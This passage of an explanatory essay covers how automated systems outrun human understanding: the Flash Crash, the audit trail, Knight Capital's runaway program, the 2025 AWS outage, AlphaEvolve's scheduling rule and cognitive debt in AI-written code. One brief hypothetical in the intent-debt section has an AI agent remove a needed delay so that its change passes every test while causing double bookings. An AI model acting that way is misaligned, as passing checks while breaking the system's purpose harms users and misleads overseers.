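A readable rule doesn't necessarily help the people at the crossing either. In *GPLight+* (2025), Liao, Mei and Zhang argued that drivers waiting at a red light should be able to anticipate the next change. But a driver can't count the cars in every lane and work out L × D², even if the city publishes the formula. Drivers and pedestrians would probably learn more from a cycle that takes about the same time every day.

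## High-speed trading and the record kept of it

Unlike a traffic signal, which responds to cars, a trading program responds largely to other trading programs. On an electronic exchange, people and programs post offers to buy or sell at a given price, and the exchange matches them. *Market makers* are firms that post both kinds of offer and earn the small difference between the two prices. *High-frequency traders* buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. A market has *liquidity* when enough offers are waiting that a large sale hardly moves the price.

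Suppose a pension fund uses a program that splits a large sale of shares into small batches. The fund tested it when market makers kept buying until the price had fallen by 1%. After a bad week, one market maker sets its own program to stop buying after a fall of 0.5%. Its competitors notice its bids disappearing early and lower their limits too. The fund's program hasn't changed and its manual is still correct, but the same sale will now push the price down further. The fund's knowledge of the market is out of date, and nobody told it about the changes because trading firms keep their methods secret.

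In the earlier cases, one organization ran the optimizer and chose what it should improve. In a market, each firm adjusts its programs for its own profit, and nobody designs the whole system. Kephart's remark that one learning component changes the environment of all the others applies to ordinary trading on a stock exchange. Only an exchange or a regulator can slow every firm down at once or keep a record that covers them all.

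### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points. It soon recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points lower, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The official account comes from the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

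Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, so selling it protected the fund against a fall in the shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

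The 9% limit was less cautious than it looked. High volume usually means many buyers, but much of this volume came from high-frequency traders selling to one another. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them "aggressively", according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Each resale added to the volume, and the program responded by selling more.

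A small model shows how this can happen without anyone changing the rule. Suppose other traders exchange B contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells changes hands m more times as fast traders pass it on. If V is one minute's volume, the next minute's volume is

V′ = B + 0.09 × (1 + m) × V

When 0.09 × (1 + m) is below 1, volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09(1 + m)). The table uses an invented B of 10,000.

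| Times fast traders resell each contract | Contracts traded per minute | Contracts the program sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 21,739 | 1,957 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 9,000 |

At 11 resales the multiplier is 1.08, so volume keeps rising and the program sells faster every minute. The fund manager could have known the 9% rule perfectly and still misjudged how fast the program would sell, because that depended on what other firms' programs did with the contracts.

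By 2:45 hardly anyone outside this group was buying. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price steadied and began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

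The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, described how arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between markets, carried the disruption to other venues within minutes. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. Some firms reduced their offers and others withdrew completely. Sell orders then reached placeholder offers that market makers had never expected anyone to accept. Shares in some well-known companies sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. By 3 p.m. most prices were close to their earlier levels.

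Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many firms stopped buying at once that share prices fell further. The exchange's pause worked differently because it stopped the sellers too.

### Five months to explain a few minutes

The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash. By then they had analysed trades in over 19 billion shares, and the best offers for more than 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). The final report followed on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. Investigators had to combine records from different markets and interviewed traders to find out why programs had stopped.

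Commentators still disagreed about the cause after the report came out. MarketWatch blamed an algorithm in its headline, while Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit". In *The Telltale Trade*, a column for WatersTechnology, Daly denied that the cause was systemic and blamed a badly timed trade by someone who couldn't see the full depth of the market. These accounts largely agree about the events but differ on what to call the cause. During the recovery, prices rose for several minutes while the program was still selling, which is evidence against blaming the sale alone.

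In 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. They alleged that he had contributed to the crash by *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders with orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. People still dispute how much he contributed, partly because he had switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall.

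Spoofing is hard to find in a record of completed trades, because the misleading orders never become trades. The system that US regulators traditionally used to request data from brokers began as paper questionnaires on blue forms. It is now electronic but still covers only executed trades.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of orders across the US stock and options markets, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. In 2012, the SEC required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to create this Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), and it approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA reported that the CAT was fully running in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. The CAT received 154 trillion events that year, which probably makes it the largest attempt at a change log in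 any of these cases.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains how the consolidated audit trail works. Exchanges and brokers report when an order originates, where they send it, and whether anyone changes, cancels or executes it. Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker sends an order for 600 to one exchange, which executes it, and an order for 400 to another. The broker then cancels the second order and sends the 400 to a third exchange. Each firm reports its own part under its own identifiers. The central system links the reports and gives them a common number, so an investigator can follow the order from beginning to end without asking each firm for its records.

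This chain doesn't show why the broker's program cancelled the 400 shares. It might have reacted to a price, followed a timetable or malfunctioned. The CAT also doesn't record changes to the programs that trade. If a firm halves the price fall at which its program stops buying, the CAT receives only the orders the program places afterwards, not the new setting.

Investigators can infer some rules from such data, like one that keeps sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume. But they would still have to ask whether the fund manager had left price out of that rule by choice or by mistake.

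The CAT would have missed the 2010 sale anyway, because it covers shares and options but not futures. It would have shown the second half of the crash, in individual shares, in far more detail than investigators had at the time. They would still have needed the futures exchange's own records for the E-Mini.

Even the order of events can be uncertain. The SEC's latest proposal would let most firms' clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for a fast program to react many times. An exchange records the sequence in which orders reach it, but the combined record may not show which of two firms decided to act first.

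### What the record costs

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget exceeded $248 million. The exchanges and brokers, who pay for it through fees, understandably complain, but the amount of data has grown even faster than the cost. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| | Expected in 2016 | Later figure |
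|---|---|---|
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |
| Cost per year | $55.8 million | $248 million (2025 budget) |
| Cost per million records | $3.82 | $1.61 |

The system cost less per record than planned, but it had to process over ten times as many records. Much of the increase depends on how firms choose to trade. The SEC calculated that the typical daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. When one market maker updates its prices more often, its competitors have reason to do the same, and every update adds to the record.

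The SEC began relaxing the requirements in 2025, and the 2026 budget fell to about $156 million. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) approved further savings, which include deleting data more than three years old. Investigators can keep data they have already extracted for a case, but after three years they won't be able to search the CAT for something nobody suspected at the time. Sarao's case took almost five years to reach a charge. Deleting old market data is still a reasonable way to save money, because it is rarely urgent.

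### Privacy, and who should run it

The original plan also called for a database of the investors behind the orders, including their names, addresses and social security numbers. The American Securities Association called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Other critics warned of "Orwellian" threats to privacy (PLANADVISER, *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups*). Their objection is strong because a single break-in could expose millions of people whom no regulator had any reason to investigate. A lapse involving sensitive data at the SEC itself added to the concern.

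The SEC has largely accepted this argument. It dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers in 2020 and, for most US investors, names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it allowed the exchanges and FINRA to delete the personal details they already held. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's orders across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name. This slows down an investigation of a particular person but has little effect on reconstructing a crash, because investigators mainly need the orders and their times for that.

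Disputes over the CAT's funding and control have been harder to settle. A federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement in 2025, and opponents have challenged its replacement. The industry association SIFMA blamed the CAT's governance for "insular decision making" and cost overruns in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. In April 2026 the SEC opened a full review with a concept release, in which it even asked whether the CAT was necessary, as the law firm Katten points out in *The CAT's Ninth Life*.

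The review has since led the SEC to propose a rule, on 20 November, that would replace the 2012 requirement and bring the CAT under the SEC's control. The SEC's chairman had announced in August that staff would draft it, in the letter *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (Atkins, 2026). Firms would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or an organization it appoints. Congress would pay for the system out of the federal budget. SIFMA (2026) supported the plan, and Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel had already supported paying for the CAT this way. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and Atkins expected that the transition would probably not finish before late 2027.

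This plan would make one body responsible for both the cost of the record and its usefulness. The record would also depend on money that Congress could cut in a year when no recent crash had shown why the record is needed. The reported data would stay much the same, so investigators would still have to ask firms why their programs had acted as they did.

### Cancelling the extreme trades

After the Flash Crash, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the worst of the fall. Cancelling a trade returns the shares to the seller and the money to the buyer, but it could not undo what traders had already done in response to some of these trades.

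Suppose a share was worth $40 before the crash. A trader buys 1,000 at $10 and immediately sells them at $30, for a profit of $20,000. The purchase was 75% below the earlier price, so the exchange cancels it. The sale was only 25% below, so it stands. She now has to deliver 1,000 shares that she no longer owns. If the price has returned to $40, she pays $40,000 for shares she sold for $30,000, so cancelling only the purchase has turned her profit into a loss of $10,000.

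Any cut-off also treats similar people very differently. Somebody who sold that $40 share for $15.60 (61% below the earlier price) got it back, but somebody who sold it for $16.40 (59% below) did not.

The exchanges and FINRA chose the 60% threshold for cancelling trades after the event. Traders told investigators that this concerned them, and the official report concluded that uncertainty over which trades will stand can make firms less willing to buy. Unclear cancellation rules can therefore reduce liquidity when traders need it most. A rule announced in advance lets traders work out their risk. Pausing trading in a share after a sharp move, which US exchanges began to try in 2010, also leaves fewer extreme trades to cancel.

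### Knight Capital's attempt to go back

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of SMARS, the program that sent its orders to exchanges. The most reliable account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order issued by the regulator, the SEC. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

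SMARS split each customer's order, which Knight called a parent, into smaller child orders. It still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg. It reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

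| | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Server with the new code | Normal trading | The new programme, working correctly |
| Server with the old code | Normal trading | Power Peg, which never stops |

The old code was harmless as long as orders arrived without the flag. On the morning of 1 August, customers' orders for the new programme began to arrive with it. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have led staff to the fault, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

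When the market opened, the eighth server began sending child orders without end. Staff looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This reactivated Power Peg on those servers too, which the SEC found "worsened the problem".

Knight's staff went back to the last working version, which is usually a sensible response to a bad release. But the old code was no longer safe to run, because orders with the flag were still coming in. The staff evidently thought the new code was at fault, when the problem was that one server didn't have it. Someone who knew that the eighth server was different could have copied the new code to it or switched that server off.

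In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades, involving over 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it hadn't meant to sell. It lost over $460 million on these positions. The exchanges let most of the trades stand. The SEC didn't calculate how much of the loss came from the failed rollback. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

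People made this change, not an optimizer, and they made it once. An optimizer that updated the servers every day would create more chances for one to differ from the others, but it could also compare all eight after each update, which nobody at Knight did.

A much simpler fallback was to disconnect SMARS from the market. Customers' orders would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the unwanted trades would have stopped. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to do this. Knight also lacked an automatic check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in. Such a check could have stopped the program without anyone knowing about Power Peg, much as the five-second pause in 2010 worked without anyone knowing who was selling. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't display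 the limit, so staff had to remember it.

Knight's written description of its risk controls was also incomplete and partly wrong, and staff had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could review the controls.

The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when it tested its disaster recovery over a weekend using invented data. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to set prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It restricted the system involved and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but it didn't look into whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

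## Cloud systems that reconfigure themselves

One person could have compared Knight's eight servers by hand. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, has far too many machines for that, so software continually reconfigures the system. It rewrites the address records that tell customers' programs which machines to contact, assigns jobs to servers, and adds or removes capacity as demand changes and machines fail. DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), maintains hundreds of thousands of address records, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

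Operators give this software goals, such as adding capacity or sending less traffic to one site, and it works out what that means for each record. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained this arrangement in a talk whose transcript Kazuya published in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. He added that automation now makes most of the high-level requests too. This is close to what Kephart and Chess proposed in 2003.

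On the night of 19 October 2025, the software deleted DynamoDB's address in AWS's largest region, in Northern Virginia. The resulting outage lasted about 15 hours and disrupted thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat (Gergely Orosz, *How AWS deals with a major outage*, 2025).

### Plans and the programs that apply them

The internet's address system, DNS, translates a service's name into a numerical address that a program can connect to. For DynamoDB, the address belongs to a *load balancer*, which spreads requests over hundreds of servers. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, each with a weight that sets its share of the traffic. If a region had only two, with weights of 100 and 150, they would receive 40% and 60% of the requests.

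The software updates the records like this:

1. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a *plan*, a text file that lists the balancers and their weights.
2. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, look for the latest plan. They run in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one copy fails.
3. An Enactor builds a complete new set of records beside the existing one, then switches the service's name to point to the new set. The old set stays in place for a while, so going back takes only one more switch.
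4. The Enactor deletes any sets that are much older than the one it has just applied, because otherwise they would pile up.

### An old plan overwrites a newer one

The Enactors use a lock to take turns. If the lock is taken, an Enactor waits and tries again. In its summary, AWS said only that one Enactor had unusually high delays, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* listed the reason among its open questions. Howard later explained that the Enactor had failed to get the lock several times in a row and so fell far behind.

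An Enactor checked only once, before it started work, that its plan was newer than the one in use. The table shows what went wrong, using illustrative plan numbers.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109 | – | 109 |
| 2 | Waits for the lock | Applies newer plans, up to 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Gets the lock and applies plan 110 | Begins deleting old plans | 110 |
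| 4 | – | Deletes plan 110 | None |

The slow Enactor's check was correct in step 1 but out of date by step 3. Software can act on old information, as the operator in the booking example did. A second check at the moment of the switch should have prevented the error.

Step 3 would have done little harm by itself. An old plan sends traffic to the balancers in outdated proportions until a newer plan replaces it, and the designers had allowed for that. Step 4 removed every address, so programs that looked up DynamoDB received a valid reply with no address and no error message.

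The Planner was still producing good plans, so the next one should have fixed the problem almost at once. But whenever an Enactor switched plans, it also updated a rollback record, which pointed to the plan being replaced so that operators could return to it quickly. Now no plan was in use, and the code couldn't handle a rollback record that pointed to nothing. Because each update was all-or-nothing, this failure cancelled the new plan as well, and all three Enactors were stuck.

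In Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), Hochstein counts five mechanisms that combined to cause this failure: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. AWS had added each one to make the system more reliable or easier to reason about. Knight's staff made things worse by rolling back to a state they had misjudged, but at AWS the preparation for a rollback was enough to block new plans.

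### Repair by hand

Engineers first investigated the wrong problem. Gavin McCullagh, who worked on the incident at AWS, told Orosz that an unrelated network problem had begun in the same minute. Automatic diagnosis suggested it as the cause, and the response team concentrated on it until 12:26 a.m., when a colleague's message made them realize that something bigger was wrong. The DynamoDB team had hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. By 12:38 the engineers knew that the address records were at fault.

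They had never had to overwrite these records by hand, because the automation had always done it. They had practised for cases where updates stopped, but many of their repair tools needed a working Enactor. The records also had long random identifiers instead of readable names. Howard called this a sound choice for machines, but said it slowed down tired people in the middle of the night.

At 1:15 the team forced the correct addresses into AWS's internal network, which restored some internal services and important repair tools. The engineers then found that backup sets of records had survived, so they stopped the automation and replaced the broken pointer with one that led to a backup. An engineer or an AI agent with an undo function has to stop the automation before making such a repair, or it may interfere. The public records were correct again at 2:25, and customers could connect by 2:40,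 once their systems had discarded stored copies of the empty reply.

### Servers without leases

The outage continued after DynamoDB recovered. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, tracks its physical machines with a program called DropletWorkflow Manager. The program holds a *lease* on each machine and checks the machine's state every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases expired during the night. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

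When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to restore the missing leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. This can go on indefinitely. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100,000 machines need a lease at once, the program handles 500 requests a minute, and each request expires after 10 minutes. The first 5,000 succeed. The other 95,000 expire but stay in the queue, and the program needs another 190 minutes to work through them. By then the repeat requests behind them have expired too. If engineers instead empty the queue and admit only 5,000 requests every 10 minutes, every machine has a lease after 200 minutes.

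According to AWS, this situation had "no established operational recovery procedure", and engineers tried not to cause further problems. After trying several measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted selected copies of the program, which cleared the queues of those copies. By 5:28 all the machines had leases.

New virtual servers could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings until 10:36. Another automatic system, a health checker, tested new servers before their settings had arrived. It marked working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. The extra work slowed the checks and triggered an automatic *failover*, which took more capacity out of use. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover, and all the healthy equipment returned to service.

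An expert interviewed by the University of New Hampshire has worked on *metastable failures*, which continue after their original cause is gone. The queue of expired requests fits that description. The expert said that researchers were still far from understanding how such outages develop.

### How much of the delay came from not knowing

The table divides the 14 hours until EC2's full recovery into stages, using AWS's times.

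| Stage, Pacific time | Length | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. – 12:38 a.m. | 50 min | Finding the cause |
| 12:38 – 2:25 a.m. | 1 h 47 min | Repairing the records by hand |
| 2:25 – 4:14 a.m. | 1 h 49 min | Finding a way to restore the leases |
| 4:14 – 5:28 a.m. | 1 h 14 min | Restarting and restoring leases |
| 5:28 – 10:36 a.m. | 5 h 8 min | Backlog of network settings |
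| 10:36 a.m. – 1:50 p.m. | 3 h 14 min | Returning gradually to normal load |

The software fault explains why the address disappeared and why the automation couldn't restore it. People spent most of the first three stages working out what was wrong or what to do. These stages took 4 hours and 26 minutes, just under a third of the total. A team with perfect knowledge would still have needed some of that time, but leases kept expiring until DynamoDB returned, so every minute of uncertainty before 2:25 added to the later backlog.

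Some commentators blamed the delay on experienced staff leaving Amazon. Landymo, in *Head in the Cloud*, quotes Corey Quinn's argument that a company can hire DNS experts but not the person who remembers which odd component contributed to past outages. McCullagh's account contradicts this explanation for DynamoDB. Five of the engineers who had built the Enactor joined the call that night, and the seven DynamoDB engineers on it had more than 50 years at Amazon between them. McCullagh works for AWS and so has a reason to defend it, but the claims about who was on the call are specific.

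The builders' difficulty was closer to the fading skill Bainbridge described than to outdated knowledge. A backup set contained usable addresses, so they didn't need to remember which balancers the last plan had listed, but they had never done this repair without the automation. The lease problem was harder in another way, because staff had no prepared procedure to practise.

After the outage, engineers built a *formal model*, a mathematical description that lets software check every state a system can reach. They used it to find that the original design did not contain the timing fault. The code had diverged from the design in small ways over the years, so anyone who relied on the design documents would have had an outdated understanding of the system. This helps explain how the fault survived, but it had little effect on how long the repair took.

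The records of what had happened were also hard to use. The Planner's text files can show what was planned, and AWS can store old files. But to find out which Enactor had done what, engineers had to match up the timing of events in megabytes of logs from three systems. People had added lines to these logs over the years for other purposes. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, found an anomaly at 11:49:33 p.m. The anomaly came more than a minute after the failure began, so it was an effect of the fault, but it helped the engineers narrow their search.

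Hochstein praised the talk for discussing these obstacles but wished its closing lessons had covered how to design systems that are easier to diagnose in the next big incident.

### Freezing the records

By 5:38 a.m. AWS had turned off the Planner and the Enactors in every region. Engineers knew a timing fault existed but not exactly what it was, and it could have occurred in any region. They had a fix by 22 October and had turned the automation back on worldwide by the 28th.

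DynamoDB ran on frozen records in the meantime. This was a fallback configuration like Kelowna's fixed signal timings, except that it kept whatever arrangement was in place. Freezing worked because AWS adds capacity weeks or months before needing it. Howard recommends designing other systems so that they can stop in place too, provided engineers know how long the system can stay that way.

The switch for the health checker's failover was useful for the same reason. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025), Hochstein argues that engineers need manual controls like this, and enough expertise to know when to use them, because nobody will have foreseen the next large failure. AWS turned the failover back on at 2:09 p.m. and planned to limit how much capacity it could remove. Hochstein points out that this limit is more automation, which may be worth having but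 can introduce new ways to fail.

Making fewer changes would also have helped. Howard's team found that most new plans came from added capacity or traffic shifts that did not need to happen quickly. With fewer plans, the slow Enactor's plan would not have been so many generations old, and the fault would have stayed hidden. The team has considered a slow lane for routine changes and a fast lane for emergencies, but a fast lane that nobody uses may not work when needed. Capping changes would similarly give engineers less evidence that the machinery for making them still works.

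### A rule for placing jobs

Google made its automatic system easier to understand by choosing a rule that engineers can read. Its data centres use software called Borg to assign jobs to machines. Each job needs processor capacity and memory, so a machine that runs out of one can't take more jobs even if it has plenty of the other. Engineers call the unused resource *stranded*.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that searches for better programs. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. An early version of AlphaEvolve started with Borg's existing rule for ranking machines and tested replacements in a simulator, using past workloads. The winning rule was

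score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A higher score is better. The table applies the rule to a job that needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory, with invented machines.

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
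| B | 40 | 20 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| C | 16 | 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

The rule ranks machine C first, which has plenty of processors and memory. It ranks machine B last because the job would leave B with 36 free processors but only 4 GB of free memory, too little for other jobs to use most of those processors.

An engineer can also work out what the rule will do in cases she has never seen. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they are not. Borg considers only machines with enough room, so c and m can't exceed 1, and a perfectly balanced machine scores −4 at worst. If one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, the last two terms alone exceed 4, so the rule will always rank that machine below any perfectly balanced one, however much space it has. With a neural network, she would have to test many cases and hope they were representative.

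Even here the notation can mislead. The variables c and m measure what the job would use, but the code calls them "residuals", which suggests what would be left over.

The researchers tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it across Google's data centres. On average, it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity that would otherwise have been stranded. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

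Google could have trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, as many researchers have done for traffic signals. Novikov and colleagues explain that the company preferred code because it was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. This put a legibility constraint on AlphaEvolve's result, which had to be a program that engineers could read. They report that the code also performed better, but don't say by how much. If so, readability did not reduce performance here, much as with SymLight's short formulas for traffic signals.

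A second limit is that the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule may waste capacity but won't send a job to a machine without room for it. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade candidate programs for simplicity, and either count the grade towards the score or reject programs that fail the grading.

Engineers' knowledge of a rule becomes outdated when another rule replaces it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast temporary storage, which had previously taken people months. Those months also gave engineers time to learn why a rule worked. In the same announcement, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says AlphaEvolve designed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built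 it into its next chips. Engineers may find such a design hard to understand even when they can read it.

### The rule and the arrangement it produces

Someone who knows Borg's rule still can't tell from it where any job is running, because placement also depends on the order in which jobs arrive. Suppose two machines are empty, X with 10 processors and 10 GB of memory, and Y with 12 of each. Job P needs 8 of each and job Q needs 5. If P arrives first, the rule puts it on Y, which has more room, and Q then has to go on X. If Q arrives first, it goes on Y, and P has to go on X. A third job that needs 6 of each would then fit on Y if Q had arrived first, but on neither machine if P had.

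The same rule, jobs and machines can therefore produce opposite arrangements, one of which leaves a job with nowhere to run. In a real data centre, jobs also finish and machines fail, and Borg weighs objectives besides this score. To explain why a job is waiting, an engineer needs a record of the current arrangement and often of the changes that led to it.

Engineers can easily look up the current arrangement while their tools work, but during the AWS outage they had to repair some of those tools first. DynamoDB's plans were also readable text files, and the latest one listed the load balancers that should have been receiving traffic. No one could have learned from reading it that a slow Enactor had just replaced it with a much older plan.

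## Codebases rewritten by AI agents

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads of how the program solves its users' problem. The code and documents hold only part of that theory, so reading them is not enough. A programmer who has the theory can relate the program to the work it supports, explain why each part is the way it is, and see how best to change it.

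Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second team wanted to extend it and had the code, the design documents and advice from the original team, but still proposed additions that would have spoiled the design. The original team saw at once how to add the same features within the existing design. This is one anecdote, but many programmers recognize it.

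Naur considered a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up, even if the program still ran and produced useful results. People notice the death only when someone asks for a change and nobody can work out how to make it well. He thought a new team could not rebuild the theory from documents alone.

If AI agents write a program and no person builds a theory of it, Naur's argument predicts that the software will work from the first day but soon become hard to change. Tests of how well it runs today would not reveal the problem. The prediction assumes that agents cannot do what a programmer with a theory does. If they can keep making requested changes well, the program is alive by Naur's practical test, even though no person understands it.

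### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Engineers use the term *technical debt* for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. In February 2026 Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, argued that AI agents make *cognitive debt* a bigger threat. Cognitive debt is the gap between what a software system does and what the team responsible for it understands. It includes stale knowledge and anything that nobody on the team ever knew. A team can therefore have a large cognitive debt even if its code is tidy and readable.

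Storey had seen this in a course where student teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. She attributes this to the team's speed and doesn't mention whether the students used AI. There was also no slower team for comparison, so the story illustrates cognitive debt but is weak evidence of its cause.

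Her later work distinguishes a third kind, *intent debt*, a lack of recorded goals and reasons. Suppose the booking service waits 30 minutes before reselling a cancelled seat, because a partner website updates its list of free seats only every half hour and might sell the same seat. The team has technical debt if programmers have copied the delay into four places in the code, cognitive debt if nobody on the team knows about the delay, and intent debt if nobody wrote down the reason for it. Intent debt affects AI agents as much as people. An agent told to resell seats faster could remove the delay, pass every test and cause double bookings.

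The consultancy Thoughtworks rated cognitive debt "Caution" in its guide to software trends. Thoughtworks' *Codebase cognitive debt* (2026) describes a loop in which developers who understand a system less guide AI agents less well, which makes the system even harder to understand. It warns of a tipping point after which fixes introduce new faults and even cleaning up the code adds risk. It gives no measurements, so a team can't use it to tell how close the tipping point is.

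Some practitioners replied that this is just bad engineering, which clear specifications, careful reviews and thorough tests would prevent. Storey agreed in principle but argued that AI makes code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams now have to hold back deliberately for their understanding to keep up.

### Eleven days to port Bun

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and it has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Bun had many such bugs. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

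Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port its 535,496 lines by hand. AI agents did it between 3 and 14 May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, and Sumner used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so he had an interest in a good result. He also describes in detail what went wrong. The work went like this:

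1. **Guide.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then listed how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.
2. **Translate.** After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust code, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections.
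3. **Compile.** About 64 agents worked through roughly 16,000 errors reported by the compiler.
4. **Test.** Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. Agents fixed failures until the whole suite passed on six platforms. On one version of Linux, it contained 60,624 tests making almost 1.4 million checks.

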